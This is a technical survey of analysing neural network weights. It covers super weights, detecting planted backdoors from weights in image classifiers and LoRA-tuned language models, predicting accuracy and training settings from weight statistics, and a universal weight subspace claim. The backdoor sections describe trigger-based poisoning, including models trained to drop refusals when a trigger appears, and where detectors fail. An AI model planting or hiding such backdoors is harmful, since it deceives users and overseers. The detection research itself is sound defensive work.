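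Massive activations do occur in more recent models. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), those in Gemma 3 exceeded about 65,500, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and caused numerical errors. Investigators traced the problem to successive normalisation steps, so a massive activation isn't always a sign of a super weight. Some models send each token to only a few of many parallel MLP blocks, called experts, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are disproportionately important. Neither result shows that a newer model depends on a single weight. Testing that would require repeating Yu and colleagues' search on each model and comparing the effect of removing the weights it finds with the effect of removing equally large ones.

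### Telling a defect from an essential part

Very small values can mark either a defect or a useful structure. A near-zero input embedding usually belongs to a token that the model never learned, but entropy neurons write to the directions where the unembedding matrix has near-zero singular values. Removing a few extremely large weights can destroy one model and leave another unchanged, so an analyst who finds a correlation trap caused by such weights can't assume that removing them will improve the model.

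Removal tests are more informative, but their results depend on what one measures. Fixing an entropy neuron at its average activation rarely changes the model's top choice, so the neuron would seem redundant if one measured only accuracy. Similarly, removing OLMo-7B's super weights raised its perplexity more than 4,000-fold, leaving it unable to predict ordinary text, but it still answered 60.5% of four-choice science questions correctly, down from 73.3%.

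The result of a removal test also depends on the inputs used. Removing an under-trained token from the vocabulary has almost no effect on how the model handles ordinary text, because the token rarely occurs there. A test on ordinary text would therefore miss that a prompt containing the token can disrupt the model's output. It could also miss an anomaly that someone had planted to respond only to a rare trigger.

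## Detecting planted backdoors from weights

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Attackers usually plant one by tampering with the training data. For example, an attacker might add a small yellow square to photographs of many kinds of road sign and label them all "speed limit". The trained network then classifies ordinary photographs correctly but labels any sign with the square as a speed limit.

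Planted backdoors are a useful test of anomaly detection because the experimenter knows which networks contain them. When an anomaly arises in ordinary training, nobody knows in advance whether it is a defect. Researchers can train hundreds of networks, plant backdoors in some of them, and measure the share of backdoored networks that a test flags (the detection rate) and the share of clean networks that it flags (the false-alarm rate).

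### An outlying class in the final layer

The final layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. The network multiplies each row by z, the output of the previous layer, and chooses the class with the highest sum. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, worked out how a backdoor should affect these rows. After each training image, the row for a class changes by

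η(y − p)z

Here η is the learning rate, p is the probability the network gave the class, and y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the previous layer ends in a ReLU, z has no negative entries, so an image raises the weights of its labelled class and lowers those of the others. In clean training, only images of a class raise the weights in its row. A backdoor adds images of every kind, all labelled as the target class, so the features of other classes also raise the weights in the target's row, and the row's average weight should be unusually high.

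Fields and colleagues tested for this by averaging each row and applying Dixon's Q test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample. Q is the gap between the largest and second-largest averages, divided by the gap between the largest and smallest. If four classes have averages of −0.02, −0.01, 0.00 and 0.06, Q is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. If the last average is 0.01 instead, Q is 0.33. The test needs no input data and takes almost no computation.

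They applied it to 174 tampered and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. Some triggers were small coloured patches, and others were Instagram filters applied to the whole image. Lowering the threshold for Q catches more tampered networks but causes more false alarms:

| Trigger | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.0% | 8.6% |
| Patch | 95.5% | 1.8% |
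| Patch | 92.0% | 1.0% |
| Filter | 95.3% | 44.6% |
| Filter | 83.7% | 9.0% |
| Filter | 80.3% | 4.0% |

For filter triggers, Fields and colleagues report 98% detection with 9% false alarms in the text, but their table gives 83.7% detection at that false-alarm rate. The introduction's figure of 98% detection with under 4% false alarms matches the result for patch triggers only. All these rates are slightly optimistic because they chose the thresholds using the same networks.

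The test made no errors on another 40 tampered and 20 clean networks, which all had the same architecture and classified German traffic signs. The training images that a backdoor adds to its target class don't seem to explain why that class is an outlier, because it stood out whether it had 210 ordinary training images or 2,250.

The test failed on a network that estimates people's ages. The backdoor had raised the target's average weight, as predicted, but that average had been unusually low to begin with. Comparing the network with the original would have revealed the change.

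*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the same test with sums instead of averages, which gives the same Q because all the rows have the same length. The report limits the claim to universal backdoors, whose trigger works on images of any class. If a trigger worked on images of only one class, the target's row would gain only from that class's features, and the signal would probably be weaker.

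### A linear classifier trained on networks

The Q test relies on a theory about where a backdoor leaves traces in the weights. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead used a classifier to find the traces. They trained a logistic regression to separate clean networks from tampered ones, with each network as one data point and its weights as the features. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

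A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, far more than there are networks to learn from. Huster and colleagues therefore selected the 25 weight tensors (matrices or other blocks of weights) that best separated tampered from clean networks in a held-out set. They then scored each weight in those tensors by how well it alone separated the two groups, and kept the best 1,000. When all the networks had started from the same pretrained model, the researchers also subtracted that model's weights and divided each tensor by its standard deviation. In one competition round, leaving out the subtraction lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.90. The AUROC here is the chance that a random tampered network scores higher than a random clean one.

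This approach needs corresponding weights to be in the same place in every network. Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly keep its order of units, but networks trained from different random starting values don't share an order. Huster and colleagues handled these differences in order by sorting the weights within each tensor. For example, (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3). The first feature is then always the smallest weight in the tensor, whichever unit it belongs to.

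They tested sorting on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which had all started from random weights. For each of four image tasks there were 250 networks, half of them tampered:

| Task | AUROC without sorting | AUROC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Sorting discards the arrangement of the weights, so a network and a copy with the weights shuffled within each tensor would get the same score. These backdoors must therefore have changed the distribution of weight values in some layers. Larger weights alone don't explain the change. In one set of image classifiers, the average norms of clean and tampered networks overlapped too much to tell them apart, and a detector trained on the norms of all the tensors was right only 64% of the time.

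The main results come from six rounds of the TrojAI competition, in which the organisers' server scored each method on networks that the competitors didn't have:

| Round | Task | Training networks | AUROC | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
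| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These are strong results for one simple method, since competitors generally tailored theirs to each round. But Huster and colleagues don't report detection and false-alarm rates, and a test with a high AUROC can still miss many tampered networks when false alarms must be rare. If the scores of clean and tampered networks followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.96 would mean detecting only about 56% of tampered networks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and an AUROC of 0.99 would mean detecting about 83%.

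### What fine-tuning changed

Many public language models are fine-tuned versions of another public model, the base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones leaves only what fine-tuning changed. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied SVD to this difference and used the strongest output directions to look for backdoors.

A simple case shows why a backdoor might appear there. If a model trains repeatedly on one input vector v, every update to a matrix is the outer product of some output vector and v. The sum of these updates has the same form, so the total change has a single non-zero singular value. A trigger that recurs throughout the fine-tuning data should have a similar effect, although the other training examples also change the matrix.

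Zhong and Raghunathan took the top 20 output directions of fine-tuning's change to each layer's attention-output and down-projection matrices. They ran about 50,000 ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and recorded the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. During use, their monitor flags any text with a similarity outside these ranges. If a new text comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, its similarity to a given direction is equally likely to have any rank among n texts, so it sets a new low or high with probability 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 texts.

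The tests used versions of Llama 2 7B that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The backdoors came from full fine-tuning, from training on tampered human feedback, or from LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and adds a product of two thin matrices to them. The table gives the share of texts flagged by the end of the model's reply:

| How the backdoor was planted | Saved models | Flagged with trigger | Flagged without trigger |
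|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four types of trigger | 4 | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, any one of three words | 1 | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, one word | 15 | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning, two words together | 15 | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two words | 15 | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Human feedback, one phrase | 5 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The 55 saved models came from only 19 training runs, because Zhong and Raghunathan saved each fully fine-tuned model at five points. Their summary of 93% to 100% detection omits the second row. They blame that row's result on two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary conversations. However, detection reached only 69.7% on a new model with three rarer trigger words.

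These rates are per text, not per network. The directions come from the weights alone, but the monitor has to run the model and can flag a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. Finding strong directions doesn't show that a model is suspicious, because ordinary fine-tuning produces them too. In public chat models, for example, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions related to refusals, mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator.

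### Results from 2026

Two later studies judge a fine-tuned language model without running it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, studied LoRA adapters, the small files of added weights that people share online. They described the change to each of four attention matrices in one layer with five numbers:

- the largest singular value
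- the norm
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries

They then trained a logistic regression on the resulting 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 tampered adapters for each of three models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. It made no errors on another 50 clean and 50 tampered adapters per model. As in the image classifiers, size predicted tampering poorly. The norm alone averaged an AUROC of at most 0.61, while the best single statistic reached 0.82 to 0.98, depending on the model.

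However, the test included only 50 clean adapters, so even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 6% at 95% confidence. The test adapters also closely resembled the training adapters, with the same two triggers and the same sources of ordinary data.

The weights of the Llama adapters sometimes revealed what the backdoor did, which was to make the model output a word such as "HACKED". When 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, such words ranked about fifth on average in the token list for the attention-output matrix's strongest direction. When only 1% did, they were usually missing from the top 20.

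Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to identify the trigger itself. The method multiplies the change in each early-layer matrix by the vector that represents a token at that layer, and scores the token by the length of the result. The token vectors come from the trusted base model, so the method never runs the suspect model.

Raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token with its own scores in clean fine-tuned models:

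z = (score − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

For example, a token that scores 9 in the suspect model, with a clean mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has a z-score of 1. A token that scores 4, with a clean mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, is far more suspicious because its z-score is 8.

After fixing the procedure, Khilar applied it to 14 newly trained models with ordinary backdoors, based on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium. In all 14, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The models used only six different trigger phrases, but picking a trigger token by chance even once would be very unlikely.

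The highest z can also serve as a test for whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first the test flagged 2 of 6 clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every tampered model in that experiment. With only six clean models, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

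A high z doesn't show that the scanned weights produce the backdoor. When Khilar restored all of them to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

### What detection depends on

Methods that subtract a base model need access to that model, and Khilar's method also needs several clean fine-tuned versions of it. Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD directly to the fine-tuned weights instead. On the five models trained with human feedback, the detection rate ranged from 7% to 100%, even though they allowed about 10% false alarms.

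Training a classifier to detect backdoors requires many similar networks known to be either clean or backdoored. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 with the same architecture. In an earlier TrojAI round they had only about 23 per classifier, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. After they added more training networks, the average AUROC was still only 0.77.

The tampering also has to resemble what the method was built for. In round 13, where the classifier did no better than guessing, the test networks differed from the training networks in their triggers and in other ways. A new trigger alone doesn't always prevent detection. When Huster and colleagues trained the sorted version on Fashion-MNIST networks with one type of trigger and tested it on networks with another, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00. Because classifiers can also recover training settings from weights,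 a detector may partly be detecting how the tampered networks were trained. The false alarms at a low learning rate show that a harmless difference in training can look like tampering.

Larger models may be harder to check. Khilar tested no models above about 0.5 billion parameters, and cites a detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Huster and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can store a backdoor while disturbing its other weights less. Detection may also fail if an attacker designs the backdoor to evade it.

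### When tampering is rare

Half the networks in many of these experiments were tampered with, but the share among public models is probably much lower. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is tampered with, and that a test has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a collection of 100,000 models:

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

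Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged models, or about 9%, have been tampered with. Fields and colleagues report a 98% detection rate and a 3.8% false alarm rate for patches at one threshold. At those rates, 2.5% of the flagged models would have been tampered with.

Such a test is still useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, because it narrows 100,000 models to about 1,100 and misses only five tampered ones. If a second test had the same error rates, 90% of the models flagged by both would be tampered, but only if the two tests' errors were unrelated. Two tests that use the same weights may well misclassify the same models. Running the flagged models on candidate triggers would provide evidence that is more independent of the first test.

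The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the flagged models to have been tampered with. Showing that a test has a rate this low would take roughly 3,000 clean networks with no false alarms, and Fields and colleagues had 502 clean networks.

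## Predicting a network's properties from summaries of its weights

Classifiers for tampered networks treat each network as one data point and predict whether it contains a backdoor. The same approach can predict how accurate a network is or how it was trained. Anyone with labelled test images can measure accuracy directly, so these predictions are mainly of scientific interest. If a prediction succeeds, the weights must contain information related to the property, and the most useful features may show where that information is.

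### Accuracy from layer statistics

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, roughly 30,000 on each of four data sets. Every network had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with 4,970 weights and biases. The researchers chose each network's training settings at random, including the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate and the starting values.

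They summarised each layer's weights by seven numbers: the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum, the median and the two quartiles. They did the same for its biases. For example, a two-layer network with one input, five hidden units and one output might have this feature vector of 28 numbers:

| | Mean | Variance | Minimum | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
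| Layer 1 weights | 0.2 | 1.06 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Layer 1 biases | 0.1 | 0.072 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2 weights | −0.2 | 1.36 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2 bias | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The four-layer networks in the study have 56 such features. For each data set, Unterthiner and colleagues trained a predictor on 15,000 networks and tested it on the rest. Their best predictor used boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The table shows its R², the share of the variation in accuracy it accounts for. Always guessing the average accuracy would score 0.

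| Input to the predictor | Numbers per network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 (grey) | SVHN (grey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of each layer | 56 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All weights and biases | 4,970 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Statistics of all layers together | 7 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Training settings | 7 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Learning rate only | 1 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.034 |

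The layer statistics gave better predictions than the full set of weights, even though they can be calculated from those weights. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that this is because finding quantiles requires sorting, which the predictors probably can't learn, and because a predictor with fewer features needs fewer examples. The relation between the statistics and the predicted property isn't simple, since a nearly linear model with the same 56 features reached only 0.727 on CIFAR-10.

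A predictor can reach an R² this high mostly by telling failed training runs from successful ones. Many of the networks had an accuracy close to chance. Suppose half of a collection has an accuracy of 10% and the other half is spread evenly between 40% and 50%. A predictor that guessed 10% for every failed network and 45% for every other network would have an R² of 0.99, but it could not rank any two successful networks.

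In the CIFAR-10 collection, the largest bias in the final layer identified failed networks among those trained with the optimisers Adam or RMSProp. It was below 0.1 in a group of networks with near-chance accuracy and above 0.1 in the rest. Every bias had started at zero, so the largest one probably measures how far training moved the final layer.

### Transfer to other networks

Unterthiner and colleagues also tested whether a predictor trained on networks from one data set could rank networks from another by accuracy. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. Across the 12 combinations of data sets, τ ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, so the predictors put 80% to 90% of pairs in the right order. The relation between weight statistics and accuracy is therefore not specific to one set of images, though all these networks had the same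 architecture and range of training settings.

A harder test used 216 much larger ResNet-32 classifiers, the best of which reached 93% on CIFAR-10. The predictor used only the 14 statistics of the final layer, because their number is the same for any architecture. For the three network widths, τ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32, which means the predictor put 64%, 80% and 66% of pairs in the right order. This is better than chance but too unreliable to choose between two models.

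The predictions matched the ResNets' accuracy on their training images slightly better than their accuracy on new images (0.30, 0.62 and 0.50). In the small networks these two accuracies hardly differ, so the predictor could not learn to distinguish fitting the training data from generalising.

### Recovering the training settings

If training settings leave traces in the weights, an accuracy predictor could be using them. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) looked for such traces in 16,000 image classifiers with 20,000 to 390,000 weights each. They saved each network at 20 points during training, giving 320,000 snapshots, and discarded the networks whose training had failed.

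They then trained two kinds of classifier to identify the settings. One, a linear support vector machine, used 480 layer statistics and separated groups with a flat boundary. The other, a deep network, took all the weights as one long sequence. In a collection of networks with a single architecture, the deep network identified every setting except batch size (the number of images per training step) with fairly high accuracy. The linear classifier was almost as accurate, especially for the data set, the optimiser and the activation function.

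Eilertsen and colleagues show the accuracies only as bar charts, but they describe which features the linear classifier relied on most:

| Setting | Options | Random guessing | Strongest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set | 5 | 20% | Differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer's filters |
| Optimiser | 3 | 33% | Biases of the convolutional layers |
| Activation function | 4 | 25% | Average signals stored by batch normalisation in the fully connected layers |
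| Initialisation | 4 | 25% | No particular layer |

The first row makes sense, because filters with sharp differences between their weights detect edges, and the data sets differ in how strong their edges are. The success in predicting initialisation is partly unsurprising, because one of the four schemes drew starting weights with a standard deviation of 1. The two Glorot schemes, which adapt the size of the starting weights to the layer, would use about 0.09 for a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs. Training would have to shrink the larger weights greatly to hide this difference.

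The deep classifiers identified many training settings even from 5,000 consecutive weights taken at a random position, about 5% of an average network. Initialisation was among the easiest to identify. The data set left clearer traces in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones. The traces of initialisation faded fastest in the first and last layers, whose weights evidently move furthest from their starting values.

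The published version of the paper also gives the effect of each setting on accuracy. In a linear model for CIFAR-10, Eilertsen and colleagues found that replacing starting weights of standard deviation 1 with Glorot's uniform scheme raised accuracy by 1.32 standard deviations, the largest effect of any setting. Initialisation is also easy to identify from the weights, so an accuracy predictor trained on such networks could do well just by recognising how they were initialised.

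A language model's weights can show some differences in how it was trained, but not all. For *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues fine-tuned one model on one data set with six different losses. Three of the losses, including ordinary supervised fine-tuning, changed the weights in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.97. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, changed them in an orthogonal subspace. It also produced the most accurate model, which solved 93.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 87% to 88% for the others.

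### Summaries that allow for unit order

The arbitrary order of units is a problem for any method that takes raw weights as input. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) using incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units leaves the function unchanged. But averaging the original and swapped weights entry by entry gives both units incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and outgoing weight 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

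One remedy is to align the networks first by reordering their units to match a reference network's. Another is to use a summary that does not depend on the order of the units, such as layer statistics. But these statistics discard information about how units are connected, so researchers have developed summaries meant to preserve it.

In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt (2024) trains an autoencoder on the weights of many networks. The autoencoder cuts a network's weights into pieces and compresses them into a shorter code. Training also encourages reordered copies of the same network to have similar codes. A simple model can then predict the network's accuracy or training settings from its code. The first versions worked on small networks of fixed size. A later version treats a network as a sequence of pieces, so it can handle different architectures, including ResNet-18, which has about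 11 million weights.

Other encoders are built so that the order of units can't affect the result. Han and colleagues trace these to 2023 and 2024. One design turns a network into a graph, with a node for each unit and a link for each weight. Each node repeatedly updates its values using the sum of messages from its neighbours, and a final sum over the nodes gives the summary. Renumbering the units changes neither sum, but the summary can still reflect which units are connected. Probing methods avoid the ordering problem by feeding chosen inputs to the network and recording its outputs, so they don't rely on weights alone.

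### Comparison with simple statistics

Simple statistics of the weights predict the accuracy of similar networks so well that learned methods can improve on them only slightly. In a comparison by Schürholt, a linear model using layer statistics reached an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. In Unterthiner and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a neural network predicted accuracy less well from all the raw weights (0.954) than from 56 statistics of those weights (0.980).

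Learning from raw weights clearly helps with Eilertsen and colleagues' fragments. A fragment may begin in the middle of a layer, so its overall statistics mix different kinds of weights, while a deep classifier can find local patterns. A decoder can also turn learned codes, unlike summary statistics, back into working networks. Schürholt found that networks generated from learned codes performed much better than those generated by sampling each weight separately.

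Schürholt also tested how well predictions hold up when conditions change. The networks in each collection differed only in their random seed. A linear predictor that read raw weights reached an R² above 0.9 when all the networks were aligned. When the test networks were not aligned, the score often fell far below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average. Layer statistics were unaffected by reordering but sensitive to random noise added to the weights:

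| Collection | Aligned | Units reordered | Noise level 0.1 | Noise level 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.972 | −0.119 |
| SVHN | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.955 | −2.302 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.546 | −9.811 |

The thesis also has a row for ResNet-18 networks, but its noise scores are identical to those for the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, probably because of a copying error.

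Schürholt concludes from these and similar experiments that even minor departures from ideal conditions can make working with raw weights unstable. Reordering is a minor departure, since it doesn't change the network's function. But the conclusion is too strong for noise, because the predictor that used raw weights collapsed only at relatively large noise levels.

Distances between networks were just as unreliable. Among aligned networks, the correlation between similarity in weights and similarity in behaviour ranged from 0.1 to 0.78 in absolute value, and was weaker for larger models and harder tasks. When the collection contained enough reordered copies, the correlation fell almost to zero.

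### How large the networks are

The collections described so far contain networks with about 5,000 to 11 million weights, far fewer than current language models have. In March 2026, Han and colleagues still listed scaling to large models as an open question. *Weight Space Learning*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML that year, named the move from small purpose-built collections to public models as one of the field's main challenges.

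Simple spectral statistics work on models with over 100 billion weights, such as gpt-oss-120b. Learning to predict a property is harder because it requires many networks as training examples. Training thousands of large models would be too expensive, so researchers have to use published ones. Most of these are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, so they are not independent data points.

### The universal weight subspace hypothesis

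This lack of independence is central to the debate about a broader claim. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks with the same architecture use largely the same few directions in each layer, whatever their task, data or starting weights. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B.

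In its simplest form, Kaushik and colleagues' method collects the columns of a layer's weight matrix from all the models, subtracts the average column and applies SVD. The share of variance that a direction explains is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The method keeps the fewest directions that together explain a chosen share of the variance, then rebuilds each model using only those directions. For the Mistral adapters, they report that 16 or fewer directions contain most of the information in every layer.

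A commenter called modeless questioned whether the models were independent in the Hacker News thread *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025), arguing that the 500 vision transformers were fine-tuned copies of one base model, so any shared directions would be universal only among models derived from it. Kaushik and colleagues describe these models as varied in data, losses, optimisers and initialisation, but also say they did not filter or curate the collection.

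Explained variance can't settle this dispute. Subtracting an average column leaves the base model's weight matrix in every fine-tuned copy. Five hundred identical copies of a model would produce the same explained-variance curve as the model alone. If a few singular values dominate the model's matrices, that curve will fall steeply, and the copies will appear to share a small subspace. Adapters avoid this problem because they contain only the changes made by fine-tuning. But they also share a base model, and Khilar's backdoor study found that fine-tuning a given base tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task.

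Rebuilding the models and measuring their accuracy is a better test, because it shows whether the discarded directions mattered:

| Models tested | Shared base | Original accuracy | Rebuilt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five vision transformers not used to find the directions | Disputed | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Five ResNet-50 networks | Some | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Nine ResNet-50 networks | None | 81.0% | 77.9% |

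When models share a base, an important control is to rebuild them from the average model or from directions found in the base alone. If those versions did equally well, the other models would have contributed nothing. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt the Mistral adapters from the leftover directions and got much worse results, but this is a weak control because those directions contain little of the variance by design.

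The nine ResNet-50s, each trained from scratch, provide the strongest evidence for the hypothesis. They lost only about three points, even though separately trained networks have no common channel order. The shared directions may mostly describe spatial patterns within the filters, which don't depend on channel order and which depthwise networks also share. Repeating the analysis after randomly reordering each network's channels would test this. So would rebuilding the networks from the same number of random directions, since a large enough subspace can rebuild any network.

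Kaushik and colleagues' mathematical analysis shows when a shared subspace can be estimated reliably, but not that a small one exists, and they present it as motivation for the method rather than proof of the hypothesis. Their results support the narrower claim that fine-tuned versions of one base model can be stored and adapted using relatively few directions. They trained only about 10,000 coefficients in a vision transformer instead of all 86 million weights. Accuracy was 90.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.8% for full training, and 90.1% on photographs of flowers, compared with 98.8%. The evidence for networks without a common base is much weaker because it comes from a few small collections.

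### Separating the function from the training settings

Layer statistics can be used to predict a network's accuracy without revealing what it has learned. Shuffling the weights within each layer leaves these statistics unchanged, as it does the sorted weights used to detect backdoors, although the shuffled network would normally do no better than guessing. Predictors that take raw weights as input can have the same weakness. When Unterthiner and colleagues permuted the parameters within each convolutional layer, the predictions changed by less than five percentage points on average.

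The predictions therefore depend on a correlation that holds among networks trained in similar ways. The training settings could produce this correlation by affecting both the statistics and the accuracy. Several controls limit this explanation:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Predict accuracy from the settings alone | The weights add nothing to the settings | Unterthiner and colleagues |
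| Train one network per combination of settings | The predictor recognises near-copies of its training examples | Unterthiner and colleagues |
| Train every network for the same number of epochs | The predictor tracks the length of training | Unterthiner and colleagues |
| Discard failed networks | The predictor only detects failure | Eilertsen and colleagues |
| Vary only the random seed | The predictor tracks the settings | Schürholt |

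The settings alone predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.92 to 0.94, so they account for most of its variation. Layer statistics removed between 76% and 91% of the remaining error. They evidently contain information about how a particular run turned out, although a better predictor based on the settings might have removed some of this error too. The learning rate alone predicted almost nothing, probably because its effect depends on the optimiser and the starting values.

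Networks trained for the same number of epochs can still differ in how much they have learned, because a higher learning rate moves the weights further in the same number of steps. Varying only the seed removes this difference, but Schürholt's collections also contain networks saved at many points during training. A predictor tested on a mixture of these networks could still be detecting how long each one was trained.

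The strictest test would use only finished networks that differ only in their seed. Unterthiner and colleagues examined the ResNet-32 collection, which has several seeds for each combination of settings. Among networks that differed only in seed, the gap between training and test accuracy had a variance of about 10⁻⁵, or a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 percentage points. A predictor would have to detect differences of that size to show that it can tell which of several networks trained with the same settings is better. A high R² on a collection whose accuracies range from 10% to 56% does not show that a predictor can detect such small differences.
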